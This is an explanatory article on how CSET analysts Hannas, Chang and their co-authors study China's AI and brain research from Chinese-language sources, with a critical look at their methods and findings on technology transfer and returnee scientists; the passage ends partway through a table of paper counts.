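# William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and their co-authors at CSET: research on China's AI from Chinese-language sources

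## Who are Hannas, Chang and their co-authors, and how do they divide the work?

William C. Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang are analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who study artificial intelligence in China, mostly from Chinese-language plans, journals and websites. They have written together since 2019. Daniel Chou, a data scientist at CSET, has co-written most of their reports since 2020, and several other people have co-written one or two. The reports cover how China acquires foreign technology, its research on AI and the brain, and above all whether and how it is working toward broadly capable AI.

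CSET, a policy research organisation within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, opened in January 2019. In a review of its first three years, CSET reported a founding grant of $55 million and later gifts that took the total above $100 million through 2025. Donors included Open Philanthropy and the Hewlett Foundation, and their money meant the researchers did not have to depend on short-term contracts. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET and now directs it, writes in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the plan from the beginning was to combine data skills, foreign languages, national security experience and technical expertise. Hannas, Chang and Chou cover the first three between them, but they have mostly relied on outside experts for judgments about brain science.

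### Some terms

Almost everything Hannas and Chang publish is open-source intelligence (OSINT), a term from espionage that is unrelated to open-source software. In *China's Cognitive AI Research*, which CSET published in July 2023, they and two co-authors define it as analysis based on publicly available information. They use the term science and technology intelligence (STI) for work on foreign research in particular.

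Most writers in English say "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, rather than "general AI", and usually mean software that could match a person at any intellectual task. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) rejected the term AGI in *China's Advanced AI Research*, basing their argument on word order. The Chinese phrase, 通用人工智能, puts "general" in front of "artificial intelligence", so "general" describes the AI. "Artificial general intelligence" suggests an artificial copy of general intelligence, for which people are the only model. Under the Chinese wording, they argue, the goal is broadly capable AI that works on its own in new situations, whether or not it ends up resembling a human mind.

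Under their 2022 definition, a laboratory can be working on general AI without anyone there aiming at a human-level machine, so the bar is lower than a headline about "Chinese AGI" would suggest. They have not used this definition consistently. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from January 2025, defines general AI as a system that can match or surpass people in most mental skills, over many kinds of task, which makes human ability the standard again. Both reports that followed have "AGI" in their subtitles.

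A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Today's leading chatbots and agents run on these models. In 2022 the authors treated them as part of "mainstream" machine learning, which was one of three areas of Chinese research that might lead to general AI, along with brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces.

In *China AI-Brain Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) distinguished three levels of brain-inspired AI. At the most basic level, all AI counts, since the idea of intelligence originally came from brains. In what they call the "weak" sense, engineers get a machine to reproduce a mental skill, such as telling an object from its background, and the likeness to a brain is a metaphor. In the "strong" sense, researchers describe accurately in mathematics what happens in real neural tissue, and a computer runs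 those descriptions to reproduce the behaviour. The study focused mainly on the strong sense.

A brain-computer interface picks up electrical signals from the brain and analyses them on a computer, and some versions also send signals back. Electrodes inside the skull give a better signal than electrodes on the scalp, but they require surgery, which carries risks. Doctors want these devices to restore movement or sensation to patients. Hannas and Chang have also followed research on healthy people that aims to extend what they can think or do.

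### Their backgrounds

Hannas came to AI through languages. According to CSET, he started out on submarines and as a cryptanalyst of foreign ciphers. He studied Chinese and Russian history at Temple University and Chinese at the University of Chicago, then took a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania. Between degrees he studied and taught in Seoul and Taipei. Later he taught Chinese and Korean as an assistant professor at Georgetown while monitoring Asian-language publications for the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. He rose to the CIA's Senior Intelligence Service and was the agency's senior expert for China open-source analysis. He described himself in Senate testimony as a founding member of CSET.

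Hannas's first two books, *Asia's Orthographic Dilemma* (1997) and *The Writing on the Wall* (2003), were about writing systems. He turned to the subject he brought to CSET with *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), of which he was the primary author. His background in linguistics is still useful, because dozens of Chinese characters can share one spelling in the Latin alphabet, and a name like "Zhu, S." on an English-language paper may fit many scientists. To find out which Chinese researchers are working on what, analysts have to match such names back to characters. In the July 2023 report, Hannas and his co-authors refer readers to his 1997 book for this problem.

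According to CSET's profile *Huey-Meei Chang*, Chang has a degree in mathematical statistics from National Taipei University. Her first job was as a data analyst at the Institute of Biomedical Sciences of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. After emigrating to the United States, she taught Chinese-language document analysis at US government agencies for 12 years. She joined CSET in 2019. Hannas had also worked with Chinese documents, reading them for the CIA.

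Chou has a mathematics degree from Caltech and a master's in computer science from Johns Hopkins. According to CSET's profile *Daniel Chou*, he earlier analysed geospatial and text data for government clients at the company Defense Group. Catherine Aiken, a co-author in 2020, is a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Maryland. She joined CSET as its survey specialist and, according to CSET's profile *Catherine Aiken*, went on to run its data science and research.

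All four were still on CSET's staff list, *Our Team*, in July 2026: Hannas as lead analyst, Chang as senior China S&T (science and technology) specialist, Chou as data scientist and Aiken as director of data science and research.

### Who does what

The evidence for the division of labour is thin and a little odd. It consists of bylines, author notes and thanks.

Hannas and Chang share the cover of *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019) and both sign its introduction, but a note inside lists Hannas as "author" and Chang as "contributing author". Their credits became more equal over the next four years. Hannas co-edited the essay collection *China's Quest for Foreign Technology* (2021), and O'Reilly's page for the book lists Chang among the contributors. By 2023 the two were joint editors of a second collection, *Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence*, and in May of that year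 Chang's name came first on their study of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. Hannas is usually named first. Since that order is not alphabetical, he probably leads the work, but this is a guess from the covers.

The 2020 report has five names on the cover, but only Hannas and Chang signed the preface, where they thank the other three for one task each. Jennifer Wang supplied subject expertise, Aiken helped conduct a survey of Chinese scientists, and Chou did the "data crunching". Hannas and Chang therefore probably wrote the text with support from the others. Wang's standing as an author is uncertain, because when Hannas and Chang cited the report in July 2023, they listed four authors and left her out. A Jennifer Yunyan Wang, presumably the same person, read the 2023 manuscript for them.

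| Date | Report | Authors besides Hannas and Chang |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* | none |
| September 2020 | *China AI-Brain Research* | Wang, Aiken, Chou |
| January 2021 | *China's STI Operations* | none |
| July 2022 | *China's Advanced AI Research* | Chou, Brian Fleeger |
| May 2023 | *Spotlight on Beijing Institute of General Artificial Intelligence* | none (Chang first) |
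| July 2023 | *China's Cognitive AI Research* | Max Riesenhuber, Chou |
| March 2024 | *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* | Chou, at least |
| 2024 | A study of overseas scientists who return to China | Chou, at least |
| January 2025 | *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* | Riesenhuber, Chou |
| May 2025 | *Wuhan's AI Development* | Chou |
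| December 2025 | *China's Embodied AI* | Valentin Weber, Chou |

The December 2025 report, on AI in physical bodies such as robots and drones, seems to be the latest joint study. CSET's *Peer Watch* page listed no newer one in October 2026. Hannas and Chang have also written for other publishers. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021), published in the journal *PRISM*, covers the same subject as their 2020 report.

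Chou is on eight of the eleven reports, which makes him by far the most frequent co-author. Aiken co-authored only one, but later helped with reviewing and editing. The authors thank her for a "detailed review" of the 2022 report and, along with Toner and two others, for editing the December 2025 report. Toner was also the 2022 report's "red teamer", assigned to attack its argument before publication.

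The remaining co-authors joined for particular subjects. Riesenhuber, a professor of neuroscience at Georgetown University Medical Center and co-director of the university's Center for Neuroengineering, was a co-author in July 2023 and January 2025. He also read the manuscript of CSET's *China's Embodied AI*, which cites a personal communication from him in its notes. Weber, who studies cybersecurity and AI at the German Council on Foreign Relations, co-authored only that report. (The council's catalogue entry lists Weber as sole author, followed by a note with all four names, so bylines are limited evidence of who did what.) Fleeger was a co-author in 2022. That report's introduction acknowledges eleven people, most of them for a stated task, but does not explain Fleeger's part.

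Most of the scientists on this list study the brain. Besides Riesenhuber, they include Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, whom the authors thanked in 2020 for comments they had "borrowed freely" from in their account of brain mapping. None of the outside scientists they credit for help with substance is included for expertise in building large language models. This mix suits reports about brain-inspired AI, but it is less suited to judging how brain-inspired work compares with mainstream AI, a comparison that the later reports increasingly prompt.

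It is unclear how Hannas and Chang split the daily work. Both read Chinese and have handled data professionally, and their prefaces and author notes do not make clear who runs the searches, makes the first selection of papers or writes the drafts. Their public roles are easier to distinguish. Hannas has testified before congressional committees without Chang, while the two have given joint interviews to *The Diplomat* and co-written an opinion piece in *Newsweek*.

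### Their place within CSET

Peer Watch is the formal name for what is loosely described as CSET's "China analysis team". CSET's *Peer Watch* page describes it as a "line of research" on how countries such as China promote their own science and acquire technology by legal, illegal and "extra-legal" means. The page lists Hannas, Chou and Chang as staff. It also carries items by colleagues from elsewhere in CSET, including a blog post on China's proposals for governing AI, so the label is partly a way to group publications.

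CSET has changed its name for this work. The *2024 Annual Report* (2025) put the work under the heading "China AI". The next year's report listed a "Peer Watch team" alongside six others, and in August 2026 CSET's website listed Peer Watch as one of ten research areas, none of them named "China".

Hannas and Chang are not involved in much of CSET's research on China. The Applications team studies what the Chinese military buys, and others at CSET have written on Chinese chipmaking, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and China's collection of medical data. When a newspaper reports that "CSET finds that China...", the byline on the CSET paper shows whether Hannas and Chang wrote it.

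The groups share support staff. CSET keeps a translation service because it sees a foreign language as "soft encryption" on documents that are otherwise public. By early 2022 the service had produced 357 translations of Chinese and Russian texts, 118 of which were free to read on CSET's website because copyright allowed it. Ben Murphy, the translation manager, edited translations for the July 2023 report. The data team maintains the merged corpus, CSET's combined collection of scholarly records from Chinese and international databases. Its deputy director, Ronnie Kinoshita, matches the team's projects to what analysts across the organisation need, according to CSET's profile *Ronnie Kinoshita*.

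Chou's other work shows how this sharing operates. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. "Military-civil fusion" is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into defence work. Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick are the China and military specialists, and Chou is the data scientist. They sorted the notices with lists of Chinese keywords and an OpenAI language model, and a person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. This procedure was far more automated than the selection by hand that Hannas and Chang used in July 2023. Aiken gave feedback and Murphy helped with translation, and both supported *China's Embodied AI* three months later.

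McFaul and colleagues thank three outside reviewers, one of them anonymous. Hannas, Chang and their co-authors name everyone they thank for reading *China's Embodied AI*. The three readers from outside CSET include Riesenhuber, their former co-author, and Michael Laha, a colleague of Weber's at the German Council on Foreign Relations.

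## How do they turn Chinese-language sources into findings?

Hannas and Chang assume that nobody can follow Chinese technology without reading Chinese. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues dismissed the opposite belief as a "China myth" and wrote that most of the valuable material is hidden from people who can't read the script. They assert this more than they prove it, but it is plausible for material that seldom reaches English, such as local government notices, recruitment pages and lists of research grants. Chinese scientists also publish in English, including at the leading AI conferences, so Chinese-language sources alone are not enough. The team's 2020 count of papers left out everything in English, but their 2023 study covered both languages.

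### The eight steps of the 2023 study

CSET's July 2023 report, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, has the fullest account of the method. The authors wanted to know whether Chinese scientists who talked about general AI were publishing research to match. They followed eight steps:

1. Write search terms in Chinese and English that cover the field.
2. Run the terms through journal databases and on the internet.
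3. Narrow down the results with an expert's help.
4. Search again, using details of the selected papers such as authors, laboratories and funding codes.
5. Combine the collections and work out which names refer to the same person or institution.
6. Have experts assess what the papers contain and how good they are.
7. Identify the leading people and institutions.
8. Judge the state of the field and where it is heading.

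The team based its search terms on "bottlenecks", abilities that AI lacked and that brain research or better algorithms might supply. It sorted these into a dozen categories, including memory, perception, awareness and "sensemaking", which covered reasoning, causation and common sense. Large language models came under "generative", which was not a specific focus. The team checked that Chinese translations of English terms were authentic, and did the same for English translations of Chinese terms.

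They searched for the terms in CNKI, the large Chinese journal database, using Georgetown University Library's subscription. They also searched CSET's merged corpus and the open internet. The searches covered 2018 to 2022 to capture work that followed China's 2017 national AI plan.

The first searches returned about 500 documents. The team dropped pure neuroscience studies and those that merely used AI to analyse brain data, and set aside many papers on brain-computer interfaces for a separate report.

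### Scoring a paper

Initial searches usually miss relevant work, and searching for more papers by the researchers already found can double the total. The team did not have time to look up everyone, so they scored the papers and looked up only researchers who had written one with 3 points or more. The table applies this rule to two invented papers.

| Test | Points available | Paper A | Paper B |
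|---|---|---|---|
| An expert considers it significant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Journal rank in the top half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Money from a national science fund or ministry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Citations in the top half, adjusted for year | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Downloads in the top half, adjusted for year | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 (passes) | 2 (fails) |

The expert has more influence than 2 points out of 6 would suggest. The other four tests can produce 16 combinations of results. A paper with the expert's approval passes in 15 of them, because it needs only one more point. Without that approval, it needs at least three of the four and passes in 5.

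Only around a third of the papers had counted as "interesting" under the scoring rule, but the rest apparently stayed in the collection. The searches for authors added about 130 papers and brought the total to 506, so there must have been about 376 before.

### From 506 papers to 850

The team then searched for leading scientists they knew from earlier CSET research, and for work that Chinese AI institutes featured on their websites. They followed CNKI's subject codes and its suggestions of related papers. As a check, they also read through the full run of a Chinese journal called *Artificial Intelligence*. To find papers in English, they used the bibliographies of Chinese articles, three journals, and the 2021 and 2022 proceedings of two major AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI.

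After several rounds of pruning, they had 850 papers. They left out thousands on routine applications such as self-driving cars and "safe cities", and many on recognising faces, gaits and emotions, where they judged the technology old and the motive more political than scientific.

To find the main contributors, they recorded three or occasionally four authors per paper, giving priority to the first author, the corresponding author and the last, who is often the senior scientist. They reduced 2,943 claimed affiliations to 370 Chinese and 62 foreign institutions. They credit five Beijing institutions with 587 papers, or 70 percent of the corpus. Both figures are probably too high, because 587 is the sum of the five separate counts, and a joint paper by Peking University and Tsinghua University would count twice.

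### The problem of names

English-language papers were the hardest to work with because the team had to determine their authors' Chinese names. Mandarin has about 1,280 syllables, counting tones, but names in the Latin alphabet normally omit tones, which cuts the number to about a third. About 7,000 common characters share those spellings, an average of roughly 16 per spelling, so a two-syllable given name could in principle stand for more than 250 combinations of characters. Surnames do not help much because there are only about 200 of them, and many English-language journals shorten given names to initials.

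The CSET researchers could not find the Chinese characters for the names of 30 percent of the first authors in English-language publications, despite decades of experience with the problem. Matching fails most often for little-known scientists, so any ranking of the most productive authors is likely to favour people who are already prominent.

### The 2020 keyword filter

The team's 2020 study relied more on automated searching. Hannas and colleagues searched CNKI for Chinese-language articles from 2010 to 2019 whose main author was based in China. They used word fragments such as "connectom", which matches both "connectome" (a map of the connections in a brain) and "connectomics". They excluded journals with words like "finance", "food" or "insurance" in their titles. The first pass returned about 22,000 documents across brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces. More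 filtering and a final selection by hand left 561 on brain-inspired AI.

The authors extracted 2,191 keywords from these 561 papers and, where they could, assigned each one by hand to one of ten research problems, such as episodic memory or planning. They discarded keywords that were too generic and papers that had only such keywords, which left 352 papers. In their view, this result alone established, "in a rough sense", that Chinese researchers were addressing the hard problems of the field.

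This is a weak test, because keywords show a paper's subject but little about its quality. Funding also affects how work is labelled. Jennifer Wang, the neuroscientist who appraised the research for the 2020 study, wrote that provincial institutes gladly took extra funding for brain-inspired research in 2016 and carried on with their existing work. A keyword count could show that as growth. The authors noticed a related effect in their own figures, where brain-mapping papers seemed to decline after 2016 partly because more of the work was now labelled brain-inspired AI.

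One advantage of the 2020 approach over the 2023 one is that its search terms and excluded journals are listed in an appendix. An outsider with access to CNKI could therefore repeat the first pass, though not the selection that was done by hand.

### The 2022 watchboard

Both studies were snapshots, but in 2022 Hannas and colleagues described a pilot "watchboard" for continuous monitoring. It was meant to search for chosen signs of progress toward general AI and alert analysts when it found any.

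The system starts with a relational database, which stores entries and the links between them, so an analyst can trace who works where and who publishes with whom. The team filled it with Chinese organisations they had already profiled, speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, staff of brain-inspired AI institutes and authors from CNKI.

They then drew up three lists. The first has general indicators, such as rising budgets, new concentrations of computing power, more breeding of laboratory monkeys and the "disappearance" of important researchers. The second has research topics that might signal trouble, including whole-brain emulation. The third has Chinese and English keywords for these concerns. The software periodically runs the keywords against the database, the merged corpus and the internet, and sends local alerts. The authors expected to keep between 100 and 200 terms, including scientists'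 names. They took that range from the linguist Morris Swadesh, who compared languages using short lists of basic concepts.

The published keyword list has some odd entries for a team whose main asset is its knowledge of Chinese. It translates "architecture search", a way of designing neural networks automatically, with the Chinese word for buildings (建筑), although it uses the right word (架构) for "cognitive architecture". It also includes "relative strength index", a measure used by stock traders, probably because it shares the initials RSI with "recursive self-improvement". The list translates "embodiment" as 体现, an everyday word for "reflect" or "show". The team's 2025 reports use 具身, so a search with the 2022 term would have missed much of the research on AI in physical bodies. The team called the lists a "first attempt" and invited experts to help improve them.

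They estimated that a working version would need about eleven people, most of them able to read Chinese, and offered to share their methods with any non-commercial American or allied organisation willing to run it.

### Xiamen and Wuhan

The authors reported two early cases, which they described as a success and a failure.

The search succeeded with Xiamen University, where the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had led an "artificial brain" project from 2008 until about 2011. Seth Baum dropped the project from his worldwide survey of AGI projects in 2017, and it was still missing from an update in 2020. When Hannas and his co-authors searched in 2021, they found a new AI institute at the university with an unusually large number of tenure-track posts. One of its professors had called solving "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones, the "key to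 AGI". The merged corpus held 93 papers that Xiamen researchers had written with people at the technology company Tencent. Five members of de Garis's old team still had posts at the university.

This is good research, but it shows little about the watchboard. The authors looked at Xiamen because they already knew its history, and no alert had prompted them. They also conceded that they had not found a "hot" AGI programme, but called this "likely a distinction without a difference". The distinction matters because a university can hire AI professors and write papers with Tencent without having a programme to build general AI, and a monitoring system that cannot tell the two apart will raise many false alarms.

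Wuhan is the more instructive case because the team missed it despite having some of the evidence. In 2020 they compiled a list of government grants for research on AI and the brain, which averaged about $115,000. Two grants to professors at a Wuhan university were for $10.2 million and $2.8 million, but the team left them out of the totals as outliers.

In mid-2021 they ranked Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers in CNKI journals and found a school at Wuhan University in second place for 2020, with 1,249 papers. The school had ranked first in 2015, so its high output was not new. The team had also missed a large AI computing centre that had opened in the city by then. They took notice after the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" there in May 2021.

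The authors blamed the lack of a "robust monitoring protocol" and asked what else they and other observers might be missing. More data alone would not have been enough, because they had removed the most informative figures while cleaning the data. A watchboard would need a rule for sending outliers to an analyst before anyone deletes them.

### How far can readers trust the results?

In 2023 the authors described several limits of their method. Anyone may inspect their spreadsheet and the 850 papers, but they chose which papers to include using expert opinion that outsiders cannot reproduce. They describe one expert's review in the scoring and do not say that anyone else rated the same papers independently.

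Georgetown's library does not subscribe to Chinese theses and dissertations, so the team could not read them in full, although the titles suggested that a higher proportion were relevant. Countries also tend to keep strategic research secret. The team responds that publications can indicate what a nation is working on without giving the full picture. Because of both gaps, the team probably missed relevant research.

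Their selection of papers creates a bias in the other direction. They deliberately excluded routine work, so their corpus cannot show how much of China's AI research is about general AI, and they say it does not represent Chinese AI as a whole. They found papers in every category they searched for, and they treat this as important evidence. It shows that the research exists, but American or German papers might well fill the same categories, and the study did not aim to compare China with other countries.

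The reasoning is also partly circular. The authors used scientists from earlier CSET research as starting points for searches. Later they noted that the ten most productive researchers in the corpus had all come up in their previous work, and called this "further support" for China's claim to be working toward AGI. They made a similar argument about institutions. Of 20 organisations highlighted in the 2022 report, 17 appeared in the corpus, averaging 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. They took this as confirmation that they had chosen well in 2022.

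Searching for a scientist by name raises the totals for that scientist and their employer, so the rankings partly reflect which names the team searched for. Ten of the 20 scientists profiled in the 2020 report worked in Beijing, and a similar starting list in 2023 would have skewed the results toward Beijing.

Still, the searches would have found little of use if these scientists had talked about general AI but published on something else. The overlap is therefore reasonable evidence that the people and institutions the team already knew do relevant research, but much weaker evidence that they dominate it. Recounting with only the 376 or so papers found before the searches by name would help show how much difference the starting points made.

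### Changes in 2025

The two 2025 reports on particular subjects did not repeat the 2023 procedure. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) covers a city they had once overlooked and relies mainly on government notices, local newspapers and institute websites. This material is good evidence of what officials and institutes have announced, but weaker evidence of whether the projects work, since much of it comes from the organisations running them.

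CSET's December 2025 report, *China's Embodied AI*, went back to counting papers, using CNKI and the merged corpus for January 2022 to September 2025. It gives totals by quarter and by institution but describes no expert scoring. The numbers are small. Tsinghua University leads with 43 papers, and the institution in twelfth place has 7. The report links a temporary rise in early 2023 to new research centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but its own timeline dates the Beijing centre to November 2023.

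In 2023 they called their labour-intensive approach "not sustainable" and asked for more automation and a larger institution to support it. Two years later they wrote that a few analysts who can read Chinese, with occasional visits to China, get only a "fractional view" of its progress. They asked for a much broader monitoring effort, perhaps modelled on China's own, and for tests of Chinese developers' claimed achievements.

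## What have they found about technology transfer and brain research?

Hannas and Chang first wrote together about technology transfer, the movement of know-how from one country to another, and turned to brain research a year later. They treat the two subjects as connected because they think China's scientists have more to work with than their own country's laboratories and budgets.

### Legal, illegal and extralegal channels

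In September 2019, Hannas and Chang sorted the ways China obtains foreign technology by whether they break the source country's laws. Legal channels include buying companies, sending students to American universities and opening laboratories abroad, such as the AI laboratory that the Chinese search company Baidu ran in Sunnyvale, California. Illegal channels include hacking, theft by insiders and breaking a non-disclosure agreement. They also listed reverse engineering as illegal, although US trade-secret law allows people to take apart a product they obtained honestly.

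They were most interested in the "extralegal" channels, organisations whose dealings outsiders don't normally inspect. In *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, Hannas (2023) told a House subcommittee that nobody can tell whether these transfers are legal "because no one is looking". One example is an association of Chinese scholars in McLean, Virginia, that passes projects to the Chinese city of Tangshan. It passed on two AI projects in 2010 and proposed eight in 2019. Another is the "two bases" arrangement, in which a scientist keeps a job abroad and sends information to China.

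The authors judged that the main practices behind AI transfers are not illegal. They did not compare open channels with theft, because they considered any espionage cases "beyond the scope of this unclassified study", as an endnote explains. They did document how many open channels there are. They searched online for AI specialists in the Thousand Talents Plan, China's best-known scheme for recruiting scientists from abroad, and stopped at 100 examples, most of them from the United States. They found that business parks for returning scholars in 22 places had AI start-ups based on work done abroad. They also cited a market research firm's count of 641 Chinese investments, worth $19 billion, in American AI and related technology between 2012 and mid-2017.

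They could not say how much either side gained from all this, and knew of "no metric" for comparing the benefits of foreign companies' laboratories in China. They were also unsure how far anyone directs the system. In the body of the report they call much of it "disorganized and duplicative" and say they usually could not trace the collection of a particular technology to the office that wanted it. But in the conclusion they write that the Chinese state, Chinese organisations and the diaspora have responded "in lockstep". Their evidence fits "disorganized" better, especially as they found that overseas associations vary in how closely they identify with China.

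### The "copycat" view and the five policy options

Hannas and Chang rejected the idea that China copies because it can't invent and will therefore always trail the democracies. They distinguished two kinds of creativity. One rearranges what is already known about a problem, and the other joins ideas from separate fields, which is how people usually picture a breakthrough. They argued that most science is the first kind and that China excels at it. They added that China's large investment makes successes more likely, and that applying an invention may matter more than making it.

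They were partly correcting themselves, since the sources they cite for the view that copying reveals a lack of creativity include two of Hannas's own books, one of them subtitled *How Asian Orthography Curbs Creativity*. They still thought that China had traditionally been weaker at breakthrough science, and they linked this to cultural traditions thousands of years old. That is a very broad explanation for something that funding and institutions could also affect.

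They had low confidence that persuasion or penalties would change China's behaviour, so most of their five policy options concern what the United States does itself:

1. Collect and analyse far more data on transfers.
2. Set standards for judging which transfers are beneficial.
3. Tell companies, universities, foreign governments and foreign students what the US government expects.
4. Make it easier for people with AI skills to immigrate.
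5. Expand America's own base in science and technology.

### How China collects foreign science

*China's STI Operations*, which CSET published in January 2021, describes a part of the system that relies on public information. Chinese rules on monitoring foreign science through open sources date from 1958. About 100,000 people work in the system as collectors, analysts and field operatives, in separate organisations at every level of government. Chinese officials turn to open sources first, whereas open-source work in the United States mostly supports secret intelligence.

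A government-run centre in Shenzhen, for example, uses AI models to search the world's major scientific databases for new trends, according to *International Science and Technology Information Center*, CSET's translation of a page from the centre's website. Anyone in the city can use the centre's tools for free.

Reading foreign journals is not misconduct, and Hannas told Bloomberg that collecting open-source material was "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's effort, as quoted in CSET's *The US Could Learn Something From China's Spy Tactics*. He and Chang have not always distinguished this collection from the rest of the effort. In *PRISM* in 2021, they wrote of a "transfer apparatus with over 100,000 operatives", apparently the same people who collect open-source material. The Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence", so the total may well include many workers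 whom English speakers would call librarians or information specialists.

### Scientists who return to China

In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) argued that China may gain more from some scientists while they are still abroad. They called this a "contrarian view". Most commentators see a loss for the United States when a prominent scientist leaves an American university for China.

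Their main example is Gao, an expert in mechanics and materials who moved to Tsinghua University in January 2024 after about 40 years abroad. While abroad, Gao held posts at Chinese institutions, sat on the editorial boards of four Chinese journals and trained more than 20 researchers who went on to prominent careers in China. An official Chinese biography says Gao had recently been spending over two months a year working in China. They describe much of this activity as what any successful scientist would naturally do, and they do not accuse Gao of breaking any rule.

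They also cited two studies of a Chinese award for young scientists overseas. In one, those who accepted the award and returned typically ranked in the top 15 percent of their peers by publications, while those who turned it down ranked in the top 10 percent. In the other, returnees' output fell by 30 percent. The first difference is small, and publications may fall for a while because a scientist has to set up a new laboratory.

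Newer evidence partly contradicts them. Shihang Ru and three co-authors followed scientists who published in highly selective journals from 2003 to 2022. SCCEI, a Stanford centre on China's economy, summarised their work in *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. The number returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and the stronger scientists became more likely to return, mainly because of a change in chemistry. Chemists who returned did better than similar colleagues who stayed in the United States. Life scientists who returned did worse, as Hannas and his co-authors would have expected.

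Ru's team also found that after a local scientist's first joint paper with a returnee, the local scientist's citation-based quality score rose by about 8 percent that year and by about 15 percent three years later. Hannas and his co-authors looked only at what returnees themselves publish, so they would have missed this gain. But the 2026 study covers chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science journals, so it offers little evidence about AI.

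Scientists have continued to leave US posts for China. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, writing for CNN, counted at least 85 who had moved to full-time jobs at Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025. Analysts at INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, call the loss of such talent a "significant force multiplier" for China. They count remote collaboration as part of that loss, and so agree with Hannas that a scientist can help China without moving there. Some scientists who return lose international collaborators, according to an academic quoted in Skillen's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*.

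### The proposed monitoring centre

Hannas and Chang regularly end their work on these subjects by asking the US government for a better way to monitor foreign science. In 2019 they wanted a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, with security-cleared staff and access to secret sources. In 2020 they proposed a body of open-source specialists, possibly outside the intelligence agencies. The next year they named it the "National S&T Analysis Center". Hannas presented the proposal to the House in 2023. In the 2024 report, Hannas and colleagues asked for a collection centre modelled on Shenzhen's and on an older institute in Beijing. In 2025 they were still calling for broader monitoring.

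In the 2023 testimony, Hannas explained that the existing agencies were unsuited to the work because their charters and budgets are for secret collection. Since the Cold War, they have also given science a lower priority than terrorism, economics, political leadership and military intentions. As a former senior CIA officer, he accepted part of the blame. Researchers outside government had also lost a shared source of material. Cheng (2020), in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, pointed out that people could now access the holdings of the government's Open Source Center only on government-approved computers.

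The authors make a stronger case that the United States lacks such a centre than that one would prevent surprises. For the second claim, they rely mainly on China's example, including its system's support for the development of nuclear weapons. Hannas told the House that the centre would collect, analyse and forecast, but also help "mitigate or interdict" threats. These roles are in some tension, because scientists may be less willing to help a centre that can get their projects stopped.

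### The cost of suspicion

Efforts to stop harmful transfers can also hurt innocent scientists. According to SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain*, departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the Justice Department launched its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2018. Two-thirds of those who left went to China. Among scientists of Chinese descent in a US survey, 61 percent were considering leaving and 45 percent were avoiding applications for federal grants. These answers suggest that fear contributed to the departures, but China was also recruiting, so the timing does not prove that the Initiative caused them.

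The Initiative began before CSET opened, so Hannas and Chang's reports did not prompt it. But their "extralegal" category raises a similar problem. Associations and visiting posts fall into it because nobody has checked them, so harmless and harmful ones get the same label.

In an appendix to the 2023 testimony, Hannas and Chang listed 18 remedies. One would bar anyone with a US government research grant from belonging to a talent programme or "technology support group" identified with a designated country. A chemist whose professional association was labelled a support group might have to choose between membership and a grant. Another remedy would extend the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people working for foreign governments to register, to members of these programmes and groups.

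Several of their recommendations address such worries. Since 2019 they have asked for a clear path to permanent residence and citizenship for foreign AI researchers. In 2024 they proposed faster citizenship for top scientists, clear rules on sharing data and an end to "prosecution for marginal infractions". They also noted that some scientists blamed their departure on racial hostility and government persecution, but set these "important ethical issues" aside.

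In *PRISM*, Hannas and Chang wrote that governments can't embargo theory and that scientists embrace collaboration. They added in a note that they "dodge the question" of whether export controls should cover basic research.

A government could welcome foreign scientists while policing technology transfers, but it would need to know which transfers do harm. Hannas and Chang asked for standards to judge this in 2019, and the first remedy they listed in 2023 was again to define which transactions are a problem.

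### Research on AI and the brain

In the September 2020 report, Hannas and colleagues described a Chinese programme to "merge" AI with brain science. It covers brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces.

Brain mappers work at several scales. Scanners can produce coarse maps of whole regions in living people. For the finest maps, researchers slice dead tissue, photograph it with an electron microscope, align the images by computer and follow each cell through the stack. They need AI for much of this work. Maps of particular cell types across an animal's whole brain fall between these two scales. Pu Muming, a leading neuroscientist in Shanghai, wanted Chinese scientists to lead an international project at that intermediate level.

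Brain maps can give AI designers real circuits to imitate, and AI can help researchers interpret brain maps and the signals from brain-computer interfaces.

The authors identified 30 institutions that worked mainly in these fields. They also counted Chinese-language papers that passed their keyword filter and a selection by hand:

| Field | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI | 8 | 58 | 102 | 112 |
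| Brain mapping | 64 | 80 | 105 | 79 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | 53 | 78 | 67 | 112 |

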